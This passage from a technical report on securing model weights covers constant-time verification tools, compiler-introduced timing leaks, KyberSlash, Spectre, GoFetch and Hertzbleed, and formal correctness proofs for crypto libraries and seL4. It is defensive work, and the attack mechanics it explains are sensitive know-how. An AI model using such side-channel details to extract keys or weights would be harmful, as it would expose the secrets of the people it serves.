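But TIMECOP also found leaks that Binsec/Rel2, the more precise tool, missed. In the LESS scheme, TIMECOP found all four code locations that the researchers reported to the developers, and Binsec/Rel2 found one. In MAYO, Binsec/Rel2 found all five and TIMECOP found none. Across all the schemes, the researchers reported 26 locations. The developers fixed five, acknowledged ten without fixing them, rejected nine and had not responded about two. Many of the unfixed locations did violate the constant-time definition, but the developers did not think an attacker could exploit them.

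One of the fixed leaks was in a copy of AES bundled with the Preon scheme. The code looked up table values at positions that depended on the key, so an attacker sharing the machine could learn about the key from the cache. A developer who bundles an old AES implementation with a weight loader could introduce the same leak.

Other tools run a program with several different secrets and compare the traces directly. *DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the executed instructions into 13 categories and compares how many of each the program used. It flagged every leaky program in a set of well-known examples. But the counts don't capture the order of the instructions or the addresses they use. Preon's table lookup runs the same instructions whatever the key, so this method would miss the leak. Two branches that contain the same mix of instructions would also pass.

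### Measuring the time itself

The most direct test measures how long the program takes. dudect, a widely used tool, takes two classes of input that should have the same running time, such as keys in which a particular bit is 0 and keys in which it is 1. It times the program many times for each class and calculates Welch's *t* statistic:

> *t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average times of the two classes, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of measurements. A large positive or negative value means that random noise is unlikely to explain the difference. Testers commonly use a threshold of 4.5. *FreeSBee* (2026), which describes a compiler pipeline for constant-time code, used this threshold when timing AES decryption on a RISC-V processor. It compared one fixed input with many random ones, then repeated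 the test with other fixed inputs because some expose a leak sooner than others.

The result depends heavily on the number of measurements. Suppose one class takes two processor cycles longer on average and the standard deviation of each class is 100 cycles. With 10,000 measurements per class, *t* is typically about 1.4 and the program passes. With a million per class, *t* is about 14 and it clearly fails. Adjonyo and colleagues aimed for about 100,000 per class, which would give about 4.47, just below the threshold. An attacker who can take more measurements than the tester may therefore exploit a leak that the test missed. *Rosita++* (2021) likewise notes that a pass in tests of this kind applies only to the inputs and the number of measurements used.

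Repeated testing increases the risk of false positives. On large samples, the chance that noise pushes the *t*-statistic beyond 4.5 in either direction is about seven in a million for one test, but the chance of this happening at least once in a thousand independent tests is about 0.7%. According to *SILENT* (2025), dudect performs a series of *t*-tests and is designed to continue until the first positive result. A long enough run can therefore flag safe code.

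The *t* statistic also compares only averages. If one key makes half the runs 10 cycles faster and half 10 cycles slower, the average does not change and the test will probably miss the leak. *A Statistical Side-Channel Risk Model for Timing Variability in Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) therefore adds the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two classes in the share of runs that finish within any given time. It also responds to differences in spread or in rare slow runs. RTLF, a newer timing tool, compares the two classes at several points in their distributions and lets the tester set the false-alarm rate.

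In the study of signature schemes, dudect raised no alerts for LESS or Mirath, although their developers fixed three leaks that other tools had found. The leaks involved memory addresses, which an attacker can observe through the cache even when they barely affect the total running time. Timing tests also cannot show which line of code causes a leak. But they run on the real processor, so they can detect leaks that the leakage model leaves out. Adjonyo and colleagues recommend them as a last check after the other tools.

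### How the methods compare

| Method | What a clean result means | Code checked | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product programs (ct-verif) | No leak under the model, for any input | LLVM code | Mark public inputs and outputs; sometimes add facts about loops or memory |
| Relational symbolic execution (Binsec/Rel) | No leak under the model for the chosen input sizes, if the search finishes | Machine code | Write a test driver, set up the initial memory and mark secrets |
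| Languages with secret labels (FaCT, Jasmin) | No leak under the model, down to the level the compiler's guarantee reaches | Source code, or machine code if the compiler proof covers constant time | Rewrite the code |
| Secret-marking (ctgrind, TIMECOP) | No leak found on the paths that ran | Machine code as it runs | Mark secrets and sort through false alarms |
| Instruction counts (DALC-CT) | The same counts for every secret tried | Machine code as it runs | Choose a function and its secret input |
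| Timing tests (dudect, RTLF) | No difference detected in the measurements taken | Machine code on a real processor | Choose input classes, keep the machine quiet and find the cause of any leak by hand |

Only the first three methods can prove that code is constant-time. For a small routine that handles a data key, a developer could use Binsec/Rel to prove that the compiled code is constant-time for the input sizes the service uses, then time it on the actual servers. Secret-marking is fast enough to run on the surrounding code, where a complete search is less likely to finish.

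### Why developers often skip these tools

Adjonyo and colleagues cite a survey by Jancar and colleagues, which found that most developers of cryptographic software did not make full use of the tools, often because the tools were hard to use. A tester has to write configuration files, mark the right secrets and interpret long reports. In the signature study, TIMECOP produced 1,835 alerts for one scheme, PERK, and these alerts came from 22 places in the source code. The researchers reported one of those places to PERK's developers. *ZeroLeak* (2023) attributes the neglect of such checks to limited resources.

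*Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain et al., 2025) reports that developers of security-critical libraries typically write constant-time source code and occasionally inspect the compiled result. This practice leaves their code exposed to leaks introduced by the compiler.

Finding a leak doesn't ensure that anyone will fix it. The developers of several libraries received reports of flaws found with *Microwalk-CI* (2022), a leak detector that runs as part of a JavaScript project's routine tests. Only the author of the elliptic library replied. He confirmed the flaws but said that he no longer maintained the package and that repairs would require major changes.

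Some recent work reduces the effort. Adjonyo and colleagues could automate the configuration of their four tools because every scheme in the competition had to provide the same functions. Ledger's tool is meant to let Rust developers check timing whenever their code changes, but someone still has to write a driver that specifies what Binsec should analyse.

Machine-written proofs have so far concentrated on whether code gives correct results. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports such proofs for existing encryption code, but they do not cover constant time. A developer needs both kinds of proof, because a constant-time tag check could still accept every tag, and the faulty comparison at the start of this section leaks the tag even though it always gives the right answer.

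### Where to use it on the path of the weights

These checks matter most in the key service, which decrypts data keys and computes and compares tags. The routines that handle secrets there are small and use fixed key sizes, so they suit ct-verif and Binsec/Rel.

The loader's decryption code also needs constant-time verification. If one data key encrypts a terabyte of weights in 16-byte blocks, the loader uses that key about 62 billion times each time it loads the model. An attacker's program on the same machine could therefore collect many observations of that key. Fast decryption code often uses assembly language or special processor instructions, so the developer should choose a tool that analyzes the final machine code.

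Creating a signature requires a private key, so the code that does it needs protection against timing leaks. Checking a signature usually involves only a public key, the message and the signature, so there is no secret for timing to reveal. But a program that checks a tag or login token against a stored secret can leak that secret through its timing. These checks are often in ordinary application code that cryptographers never review. *Empirical Analysis of Software Vulnerabilities Causing Timing Side Channels* (2023) examines timing flaws in such code and identifies common coding mistakes that cause them. Developers can avoid many of these mistakes by always calling one verified comparison function instead of writing their own.

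Constant-time proofs do little to protect the weights during the matrix arithmetic that runs the model. Ordinary matrix multiplication accesses memory in an order that depends only on the matrices' dimensions, not their values. A routine that skips zero weights could reveal where the zeros are, but a slow leak would take far too long to copy a file as large as the weights. The evaluations described above also cover cryptographic code on ordinary processors, not the GPU code that does most of this arithmetic.

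The access rules need a different kind of proof. A policy engine's decision is supposed to depend on who is asking and what the rules permit, and the requester will learn the result. If a mistake lets the backup role read the weights, a constant-time policy engine will still allow it. Timing matters in an access check only where the code handles a secret, such as a token or a signing key. A developer can move that code into a small separate component and verify it there.

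## How compilers and processors break constant-time guarantees

When a compiler translates source code into processor instructions, the rules of a language such as C require it to preserve the program's results but not its timing. For example, the repaired tag comparison combines all 16 byte differences before testing the total. Once one byte differs, no later byte can change the answer, so the compiler may generate code that exits the loop at that point. This makes the program faster but restores the leak that the programmer removed.

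If the compiler breaks a constant-time guarantee, a proof about the source code is still correct, but it no longer describes the program running on the server. Checking the machine code solves that problem, but the check can still miss leaks because the processor may do things that the leakage model omits.

### Leaks that compilers added to real libraries

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider and colleagues measured how often compilers break constant-time guarantees. They took eight cryptographic libraries whose developers try to write constant-time source code: HACL\*, Libsodium, Botan, BearSSL, BoringSSL, OpenSSL, WolfSSL and MbedTLS. They compiled these for six kinds of processor with GCC versions 5 to 13 and LLVM versions 5 to 18, at up to seven optimisation settings. Testing up to 11 algorithms per library gave 44,604 experiments, of which 37,818 finished.

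Each experiment consisted of eight recorded runs in an emulator, with only the secret key changing between runs and even the random numbers held fixed. Any difference in the branches taken or memory addresses accessed therefore came from the key. Leaks already present in the source code, such as those from AES lookup tables, were filtered out to isolate the compiler's effect.

Of the 5,716 library builds that compiled successfully, 7.5% had at least one secret-dependent branch and 6.4% had at least one secret-dependent memory access. The leaks appeared in five of the eight libraries, including HACL\*, whose developers had formally verified that its source code had no such leaks.

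| Library | Example of what the compiler did | Processors in the example |
|---|---|---|
| HACL\* | Replaced a mask with a branch or a secret-dependent address | RISC-V, MIPS, 32-bit x86 and Arm |
| BearSSL | Used a secret condition to choose which address to read | 64-bit x86 and Arm |
| Botan | Skipped an addition when the carry was zero | MIPS, 32-bit x86 |
| BoringSSL | Split one combined test into two branches | MIPS, 32-bit x86 and Arm |
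| Libsodium | Added two secret-dependent operations to its Curve25519 code | Not specified |

Leaks were more common on MIPS, RISC-V and 32-bit x86 than on the 64-bit x86 and Arm processors used in most servers. Newer compilers tended to add more leaks, and the number rose sharply with LLVM 12, which began to simplify masks more aggressively. Turning optimisation off helped, but GCC still added the branch to Botan's addition.

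These figures probably understate the problem, since eight runs can miss a rare leak and Schneider and colleagues ignored instructions whose running time varies. But they did not test whether an attacker could exploit each leak, and some may be harmless.

### From a mask back to a branch

The HACL\* leak arose in a function that chooses between two numbers, *x* and *y*, according to a secret bit *c*:

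```
mask = all ones if c = 1, all zeros if c = 0
r = (y AND mask) OR (x AND NOT mask)
```

If *c* is 1, the first half of the second line gives *y* and the other half gives zero, so *r* equals *y*. If *c* is 0, *r* equals *x*. The function performs the same operations either way.

LLVM compiles a program in many passes. A pass called InstCombine simplifies arithmetic, and it has a pattern for this kind of mask. It replaces both lines with a single operation in LLVM's internal code, *select*(*c*, *y*, *x*). A later pass decides how to perform the selection on a particular processor. For RISC-V and 32-bit x86, LLVM 13 to 15 produced the equivalent of:

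```
if c = 1: r = y
else:     r = x
```

For MIPS and 32-bit Arm, LLVM generated code that used *c* to choose between the addresses of *x* and *y*, then read from the chosen address. The programmer had used the mask to avoid such code because an attacker could observe the choice through the cache.

The BearSSL leak affects ordinary servers. 64-bit x86 processors have a conditional move instruction, which either copies a value or leaves the destination unchanged, without branching. When LLVM 15 compiled BearSSL for small size, it used this instruction to select an address instead of a value, and the read from that address leaked the condition. The affected routine performs modular exponentiation for RSA, which a key service might use to decrypt data keys.

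A programmer cannot reliably tell from the source code which masks will survive compilation. Schneider and colleagues found one widely copied routine whose mask survived every compiler they tried. But when they made harmless-looking edits, such as moving the mask into its own function, compilers introduced leaks again.

### The division in Kyber

Kyber is a method for sending a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers, and NIST has standardised it as ML-KEM. A key service could use it to deliver data keys. Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025), in *KyberSlash*, describe a timing flaw in the official reference code, which has no secret-dependent branches or addresses in its source. The flaw is in a line that rounds a secret number *t* to a single bit during decryption:

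```
t = (((t << 1) + KYBER_Q/2)/KYBER_Q) & 1
```

The line doubles *t*, adds 1,664, divides by KYBER_Q, which is 3,329, and keeps the lowest bit. The time a division takes can depend on the numbers involved, but compilers often replace division by a fixed number with multiplication, which usually avoids the problem. According to the *KyberSlash* FAQ, GCC does this on Intel and AMD processors when optimising for speed, but keeps the division when optimising for size. On RISC-V, it produces division instructions at both settings.

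Bernstein and colleagues attacked the code on a Raspberry Pi 2, where division takes at least 20 cycles longer once the number being divided reaches 3,329. The attacker sends a ciphertext chosen so that one value of *t* is 208 − 72*s* modulo 3329, where *s* is a coefficient of the secret key, a whole number from −3 to 3.

| *s* | *t* | Number divided by 3,329 | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 424 | 2,512 | Fast |
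| 0 | 208 | 2,080 | Fast |
| 2 | 64 | 1,792 | Fast |
| 3 | 3,321 | 8,306 | Slow |

A slow decryption therefore suggests that *s* is 3. The attacker can test for other values of *s* by replacing 72 with other numbers, then repeat the process for the remaining coefficients. Because the measurements are noisy, the attack needs many decryptions, up to about 1.8 million. It recovered the whole key in all ten trials, each lasting between two and just over three and a half hours. An attack on a related flaw elsewhere in Kyber recovered the key in about four minutes on a small Arm chip that reported exact cycle counts.

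The leakage model determines whether a tool can find this flaw. On the Raspberry Pi, GCC replaced the division with a subroutine that branches on its inputs, so a machine-code checker using the usual model could detect the leak. Where the processor has a division instruction, the checker must also treat that instruction's inputs as visible to the attacker. Bernstein and colleagues added such a check to Valgrind, ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic implementations, and found other potential leaks. The maintainers of several libraries have since removed the Kyber divisions.

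### Keeping the property through compilation

The most direct remedy is to check the compiled program with a tool such as Binsec/Rel. The result covers only one build, which is a serious difficulty for a public library, because, as Schneider and colleagues point out, its developers would have to distribute a certified binary for every processor and operating system they support. A model developer, however, can choose one compiler, its settings and one kind of server, and check only the routines that handle keys.

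The check has to be repeated whenever the compiler changes. For example, LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* for version 23.1.0 describe more aggressive removal of writes to objects no longer in use. This kind of optimisation may delete code that wipes a key from memory after its last use.

Programmers can also write the critical routines in assembly language, which bypasses the compiler's optimisations, but they must then write and check a separate version for each kind of processor.

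Another approach is to prove that the compiler preserves constant time. An ordinary proof of compiler correctness is not enough, because it covers only the program's results. Let *T* be the leakage trace of the source program and *T*′ that of the compiled program. One sufficient condition for programs without unspecified details is that, for each program, there is a function *g* such that:

> *T*′(*p*, *k*) = *g*(*T*(*p*, *k*)) for all public inputs *p* and secrets *k*.

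If two secrets produce the same source trace, *g* must give them the same compiled trace. A pass that deletes an unused memory read meets this condition, since *g* removes that address from the trace. A pass that turns the HACL\* mask into a branch fails it, because the compiled trace then contains *c*, which *g* cannot compute from a source trace that doesn't include it.

Conoly and colleagues show that this condition is too weak for programs that leave some choices to the compiler. For example, the source trace records the address chosen for temporary memory, so a compiler could base that address on the key and still satisfy the equation. Their Rocq proof, which covers all six phases of the compiler, therefore also requires that such choices not depend on secrets.

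Similar proofs exist for Jasmin and for a version of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Conoly and colleagues report that the CompCert researchers adapted 17 of the compiler's 20 passes and excluded programs that leave choices to the compiler. Schneider and colleagues say that verified compilers support fewer processors and produce slower code than ordinary ones, and that developers rarely use them. These drawbacks matter less for a few small routines in a key service than for a whole operating system.

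### Constant-time selection in ordinary compilers

Developers who keep using an ordinary compiler have mostly relied on workarounds. Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (2025) lists inline assembly, mask tricks and turning optimisation off. *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support* shows how masks can fail on 64-bit x86 server processors. In one example, Clang, LLVM's C compiler, turns code intended to be constant-time into a test of one input bit followed by a branch, even at a low optimisation setting.

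The proposed solution is a function, `__builtin_ct_select(c, a, b)`, which returns *a* if *c* is true and *b* otherwise. LLVM carries it through compilation as a special operation that optimisation passes must not rewrite. This operation becomes a conditional move on 64-bit x86, the equivalent instruction on 64-bit Arm, and mask arithmetic on processors without a suitable instruction (Trail of Bits, *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code*, 2025). In early tests by ETH Zürich, the function preserved constant time at every optimisation level tested, with little loss of speed for most operations.

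This function may not yet be in any standard release. It was under review in December 2025. One LLVM reviewer, Friedman (2025), said in *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* that he was "generally skeptical of this approach". The developer, Alexandre (2026), was still revising the Clang part in May 2026. The Clang and LLVM 23.1.0 release notes do not list the function among their new features, although those lists may be incomplete.

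The function also protects only the selection, so it would not have prevented the Kyber flaw. Trail of Bits has so far only planned similar support for arithmetic. According to Alexandre's documentation, the function can select between two pointers. A programmer who does this with a secret condition and then reads from the selected pointer recreates the BearSSL leak. Tatham (2025), in *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering*, notes that the guarantee can depend on the processor's configuration, such as whether a timing mode is on.

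### Instructions the program never meant to run

Processors often guess which way a branch will go and begin executing instructions before they know whether the guess is right. This is called speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it read can remain in the cache. In 2018, researchers showed in the Spectre attacks that this could expose secrets. Suppose a server runs the following code, in which *table* is public and a client chooses *i*:

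```
if i < length:
    v = table[i]
    w = other[64 * v]
```

Under the usual leakage model this code is safe, because it reads only public data when *i* is valid. But an attacker can send many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the test will succeed, and then send an *i* that points beyond the table to a byte of the data key. The processor may read that byte into *v* and use it to choose an address in *other* before it finishes the test. Each of the 256 possible byte values selects a different 64-byte block, the usual unit of cache storage. A second program on the same machine can use the cache to determine which block the processor read. Repeating this for all 32 bytes reveals a 256-bit key.

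The vulnerable code need not perform any cryptography. It only has to run where it can reach the memory that holds the key.

Speculative constant-time extends the earlier definition to cover wrong guesses. Let *d* be a list of the processor's predictions, which the attacker is assumed to control, and let the trace include instructions that the processor later cancels. The requirement becomes:

> For all *p*, *k*₁, *k*₂ and *d*: *T*(*p*, *k*₁, *d*) = *T*(*p*, *k*₂, *d*).

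The example fails because a wrong prediction lets two different key bytes produce different addresses. A programmer can add a barrier that makes the processor finish the test before continuing, but frequent barriers slow a program considerably. A faster repair uses arithmetic to set *i* to zero whenever it is out of range. An ordinary compiler may delete this repair, because it can infer that *i* is always in range inside the branch. Jasmin now includes checks for speculative leaks, and a version of Binsec/Rel looks for them in machine code. Each tool's guarantees cover only the kinds of prediction it models.

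### Prefetchers and clock speed

A prefetcher loads data before a program requests it. This is harmless to constant-time code if the prefetcher uses only earlier addresses to predict what to load. But some newer processors also examine the contents of memory, and if a value looks like an address, they fetch the data stored at that address.

GoFetch, an attack published in 2024, exploited such a prefetcher in Apple's M1 processor. The attackers chose inputs so that a value calculated from the input and the key would look like an address only if a guess about the key was right. They then checked the cache to see whether the processor had fetched that address. This recovered keys from several constant-time implementations, including one of Kyber. The programs never used the secret as an address, so the leak did not appear in their leakage traces.

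Changes in clock speed create a different leak. Bernstein and colleagues note that many processors adjust their speed based on their power use. Power use depends partly on the data being processed, so two runs can take the same number of cycles but different amounts of time. For example, a billion cycles take about 333.3 milliseconds at 3.00 GHz and 334.4 milliseconds at 2.99 GHz. Hertzbleed, which Adjonyo and colleagues cite, was a 2022 remote timing attack that exploited this effect on x86 processors to recover keys from constant-time implementations of SIKE, an encryption method that mathematicians broke soon afterwards by unrelated means.

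Developers can reduce this leak by fixing the clock at a lower speed, though this lowers performance. They can also split each secret into random parts, so that power use at any moment reveals less about it.

### What processor makers promise

Arm and Intel offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time regardless of the data they process. Arm calls its mode Data Independent Timing (DIT), and a program can usually turn it on itself. On Intel processors that have such a mode, the operating system must turn it on. Software that depends on these modes must ensure that they are on, so the setting that controls them belongs in the trusted computing base.

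Such modes cover only the instructions on the manufacturer's list. Division is generally not on it, so they would not fix the Kyber flaw. They also do not prevent speculative leaks or changes in clock speed. Their effect on prefetchers varies. GoFetch found that DIT turned off the prefetcher on Apple's M3 but not on the M1 or M2.

A hardware-software contract is a broader and more precise promise. It defines a contract trace *C*, which lists everything that a program may reveal on a particular processor. Let *H* be what the attacker can observe in a detailed model of that processor. The hardware satisfies the contract if, for any program and any two starting states *s*₁ and *s*₂:

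> If *C*(*s*₁) = *C*(*s*₂), then *H*(*s*₁) = *H*(*s*₂).

The software developer proves that changing only the secrets leaves *C* the same. Together, the two proofs show that *H* also stays the same. A contract can list only the branches and addresses of a normal run, or it can also list those of speculative runs. Including speculative runs makes the software harder to verify but permits faster hardware.

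Researchers have proved that some small open-source RISC-V processors satisfy their contracts. Vendors keep the detailed designs of commercial server processors secret, so outsiders can only test those processors. Testers run random programs and look for pairs of states that have equal contract traces but that the attacker can distinguish. Such tests have found violations in Intel processors but cannot prove that none remain.

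| What the developer has proved | What the proof excludes | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Source code is constant-time | Secret-dependent branches and addresses in the source | Anything the compiler adds |
| Machine code is constant-time under the usual model | The same leaks in the program that runs | Variable-time instructions, speculation, prefetching and clock speed |
| The same, with variable-time instructions in the model | Leaks from instructions on the list, such as division | Speculation, prefetching, clock speed and instructions missing from the list |
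| Machine code is speculatively constant-time | Leaks through the kinds of prediction in the model | Other predictions, prefetching and clock speed |
| Machine code is safe under a contract proved for the processor | Every leak in the detailed hardware model | Effects outside that model, often including power and clock speed |

On commercial servers, a model developer can currently reach only the fourth row. Running the key service on a dedicated machine removes many of the remaining opportunities for attack, because most cache and prefetcher attacks need a program on the same processor. An outsider could still time the service's replies over the network, but limiting the request rate would slow this down. At one request a second, the 1.8 million decryptions in the Raspberry Pi attack would take about three weeks, and the service could replace its Kyber key well before then.

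## Correctness proofs for encryption libraries and isolation kernels

A proof of functional correctness shows that code computes what its specification requires, which a decryption routine can fail to do even if it is constant-time on every processor. Engineers have completed such proofs for encryption libraries, which the key service and the loader use to recover the data key and the weights, and for isolation kernels, which stop one program from reading another's memory. Both kinds of component are small compared with the rest of the stack. Their tasks can also be specified exactly, because encryption follows published standards and isolation is defined by rules about which programs may access which memory.

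### A fault that tests would miss

ML-KEM, the standardised form of Kyber, works on polynomials, each represented as a list of 256 numbers. Each number is a remainder after division by 3,329, so it lies between 0 and 3,328. An implementation may store each number in a signed 16-bit integer, which holds values up to 32,767.

Suppose a programmer adds ten polynomials and takes the remainders only at the end. If all ten numbers in one position are 3,328, the true sum is 33,280, which is too large to store, so it wraps round to −32,256, and the final remainder is 1,034 instead of 3,319. With random numbers, a given position overflows about once in 440 trillion sums. The addition and remainder routines each work correctly on the inputs they were designed for, but combining them this way lets a number go out of range.

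In *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026), Apple cites such mismatches as a reason for verifying whole algorithms instead of separate routines. corecrypto, the encryption library in Apple's operating systems, runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. Apple added ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a signature standard also meant to resist quantum computers, and rewrote the most performance-sensitive routines by hand for its own processors. It then proved that the resulting code matches the published standards.

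### From the standard to the code

The claim to prove is simple to write:

> For every permitted input *x*: code(*x*) = specification(*x*).

The standard describes operations on polynomials, while the code moves machine words around in memory. Engineers therefore write an intermediate model that is close enough to the code for a tool to compare the two automatically.

Apple wrote its models in Cryptol, a language for describing encryption algorithms, and used the Software Analysis Workbench (SAW) to compare them with the C code. Galois, a software verification company, developed both. SAW uses symbolic execution, as Binsec/Rel does, but it looks for an input on which the program and the model give different results, while Binsec/Rel compares two runs of one program.

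The masked selection from the previous section makes a small example. The code and its model are:

```
code:   (y AND mask) OR (x AND NOT mask)
model:  if c = 1 then y else x
```

The solver searches for values of *c*, *x* and *y* that give different results. It finds none, which proves that the results match for all 2¹²⁹ combinations of inputs when *x* and *y* are 64-bit numbers. If the programmer had swapped *x* and *y* in the code, the solver would return a counterexample such as *c* = 1, *x* = 0, *y* = 1.

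SAW handles C well but does not support the advanced mathematics in the standards. Apple therefore moved the models into the proof assistant Isabelle for the rest of the argument.

| Link in Apple's proof | How Apple made it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| C code to Cryptol model | Engineers wrote the model by hand | SAW proves that they match |
| Cryptol model to Isabelle model | A translator that Galois built to Apple's design | The translator has to be right |
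| Published standard to Isabelle specification | Engineers translated it by hand | People compare the two texts |
| Isabelle model to Isabelle specification | More than 50,000 proof steps | Isabelle checks each step |
| Arm assembly routine to the C routine it replaces | Models of both, brought into Isabelle | Isabelle checks that they are equivalent |

For the last link, Apple only had to show that the assembly routine does the same thing as the C routine, which already had a proof against the standard. Engineers can also replace one routine without redoing the whole proof.

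Through this work, Apple found a missing step in an early version of its ML-DSA implementation. In rare cases, an input could exceed its expected range and give an incorrect result, much as in the example above. Apple says the fault could have corrupted calculations without its existing tests detecting it. It fixed the fault before release. Apple also found an error in someone else's published proof and repaired it for the parameter values that corecrypto uses.

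Apple's proof assumes that the C compiler is correct. A limitation in SAW prevented the proof from covering every message size for ML-DSA, so Apple proved the core step that processes each block and tested the rest. Apple also used testing and simulation, rather than proof, to check for information leaks, including timing leaks. The account covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA, not the AES cipher that would usually encrypt the weight file. ML-KEM could deliver the data key to the loader, and ML-DSA could sign the software that receives the key.

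Apple has published the proofs and tools so that others can check them. By its own assessment, its correctness results are the strongest for any widely deployed version of these algorithms.

### Amazon's proofs about machine code

Amazon and Galois had earlier used SAW and Cryptol on AWS-LC, Amazon's general-purpose encryption library. They proved that selected routines match their Cryptol specifications. These routines include the SHA-2 hash functions and AES-GCM, a form of AES that encrypts data and detects tampering. Like Binsec/Rel's results, some of these proofs hold only for particular input lengths, because symbolic execution works through a loop one pass at a time.

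For the large-number arithmetic behind elliptic-curve encryption, Amazon proves facts about the machine code itself. Its s2n-bignum library consists of assembly routines, each with a proof in the HOL Light proof assistant. The proof starts from the actual bytes of the routine and a formal model of what each processor instruction does. For a routine that multiplies *a* and *b* modulo *p*, the theorem has roughly this form:

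> If the processor starts at the first instruction with *a* and *b* in memory, it reaches the end with *a* × *b* mod *p* at the output address, and it changes nothing outside a stated list of registers and memory locations.

The final clause matters for security because it rules out a routine that computes the right product but also copies a secret number elsewhere in memory. Such a routine would pass every test of its answers. The proof also removes the compiler and assembler from the trusted computing base, though the model of the processor's instructions must still be trusted.

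### Code generated from proofs

Apple and Amazon began with code written for speed and then proved it correct. The developers of HACL\*, a research library whose code Firefox uses, instead wrote each algorithm in F\*, a programming language in which the programmer states properties of the code and an SMT solver checks them. A separate tool then translates the verified program into C. EverCrypt combines this C code with verified assembly routines behind one interface and chooses the fastest version that the processor supports.

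With this method, no one has to build a model of old C code and show that it is faithful. But the translator and the C compiler must still be correct, and Schneider and colleagues found that compilers turned some of HACL\*'s masks back into branches. An organisation also has to replace its existing code and adopt new tools. Apple reviewed existing verified implementations and verification tools before designing its own method, and most failed its requirements. Some did not support its processors' instruction set, and others would have required extensive new developer tools wherever Apple uses corecrypto.

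### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

"Formally verified" can describe very different results. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software, written by AI coding agents, in which a tool discharged all 49,280 proof obligations. For AES and the SHA-2 hashes, the proofs show that the code gives the right answers. For ML-KEM and the other post-quantum schemes, they show only that the code has no run-time errors such as overflows or reads outside an array, so a routine that always returned zero could pass.

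The proofs missed two defects in the collection. FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, comes in several sizes, and the code packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest. The code passed its proofs and the standard test values for that size, but the test values for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. In the code for SSH, a protocol for encrypted connections, the agent swapped two inputs to the hash that derives the session keys. Both sides appeared to connect normally, but when Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, the first encrypted packet decrypted wrongly. No proof covered the order of the inputs because nobody had specified it.

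The developer would probably notice such a swap in a key service quickly, because the loader could not decrypt anything. But if the developer wrote both the service and the loader from the same mistaken specification, decryption would still work and the error could go unnoticed for much longer.

libcrux, another library marketed as high-assurance, had a public failure in late 2025. According to Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the project, one version of its ML-DSA code produced different public keys and signatures from the same starting value on two kinds of Arm machine. Symbolic Software argues that the verification community has a habit of promising too much. A developer can guard against this particular problem cheaply by running the standard test values on every type of server it uses.

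A correctness proof also doesn't establish that the algorithm is strong. A perfect implementation of SIKE, an encryption method that mathematicians broke in 2022, would still be insecure.

### seL4 and refinement

An operating system kernel controls which memory each program can reach. seL4 is a microkernel, so it handles only basic tasks such as memory protection and communication between programs, while device drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs on top of it. A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a page of memory, only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that specifies what the program may do with that object. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4's C code matches its specification.

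The proof works by refinement. Let *A* be an abstract model of the kernel and *C* its C code. *C* refines *A* if everything *C* can do is something that *A* permits. To prove it, the researchers define a relation *R* that holds when a state *c* of the real kernel represents a state *a* of the model. They then prove, for every operation:

> If *R*(*a*, *c*) holds and the code moves from *c* to *c*′, the model can move from *a* to some *a*′ for which *R*(*a*′, *c*′) holds.

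If the kernel also starts in a state that matches the model, this condition keeps the two matched after any number of operations.

For example, a loader might share one page of memory with the serving program, which is allowed to read the page but not write to it. In the abstract model, the memory map is a plain list of programs, pages and rights. In C, it is a tree of tables made of packed binary numbers, and *R* holds when decoding the tree gives the list. If a bug in the C code sets the wrong bit and makes the page writable, the decoded list will contain a right that no step in the model could have granted. The researchers then cannot complete the proof until someone fixes the code.

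If the machine code refines the C code and the C code refines the specification, then the machine code refines the specification. seL4's developers needed to prove that the machine code refines the C code because the GCC compiler they use has hundreds of thousands of lines, probably contains bugs and may interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from the proof (Heiser 2026). On supported processors, automatic tools compare the compiled kernel with the C code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) combines this proof with proofs about the kernel's security.

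### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel could match its specification and still be insecure if the specification itself allowed insecure behaviour. The seL4 researchers therefore proved security properties of the specification, including integrity, which means that a program can change an object only if the access policy authorises it to. If the code does only what the specification permits, integrity holds for the code too.

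Confidentiality requires noninterference. For an isolation kernel, researchers usually state it one step at a time. Write *s*₁ ~ *s*₂ if an observer cannot tell two states of the machine apart. Then:

> If *s*₁ ~ *s*₂ before a step, the resulting states must also satisfy *s*₁′ ~ *s*₂′.

The Amazon Science article *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates the rule with two machines whose public registers match but whose private registers differ. A program breaks the rule if it branches on the private register and so sets the public register to 1 on only one machine.

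Refinement alone does not preserve confidentiality. Suppose the specification lets the kernel label each new object with any number. C code that used a byte of the data key as the label would satisfy that specification but leak the key. Conoly and colleagues found the same problem with choices left to a compiler. The seL4 researchers dealt with it by removing such open choices from the specification before proving confidentiality.

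### The size of the proof and its record

In 2009, the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of Arm assembly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 for each line of C it covered. Design, documentation, programming and verification took about 25 person-years, including time spent inventing new tools. The proofs have since grown to nearly a million lines as the group added security properties and more processor architectures.

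The results differ between processors. The table draws on Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and, for 64-bit Arm, the 2026 announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved |
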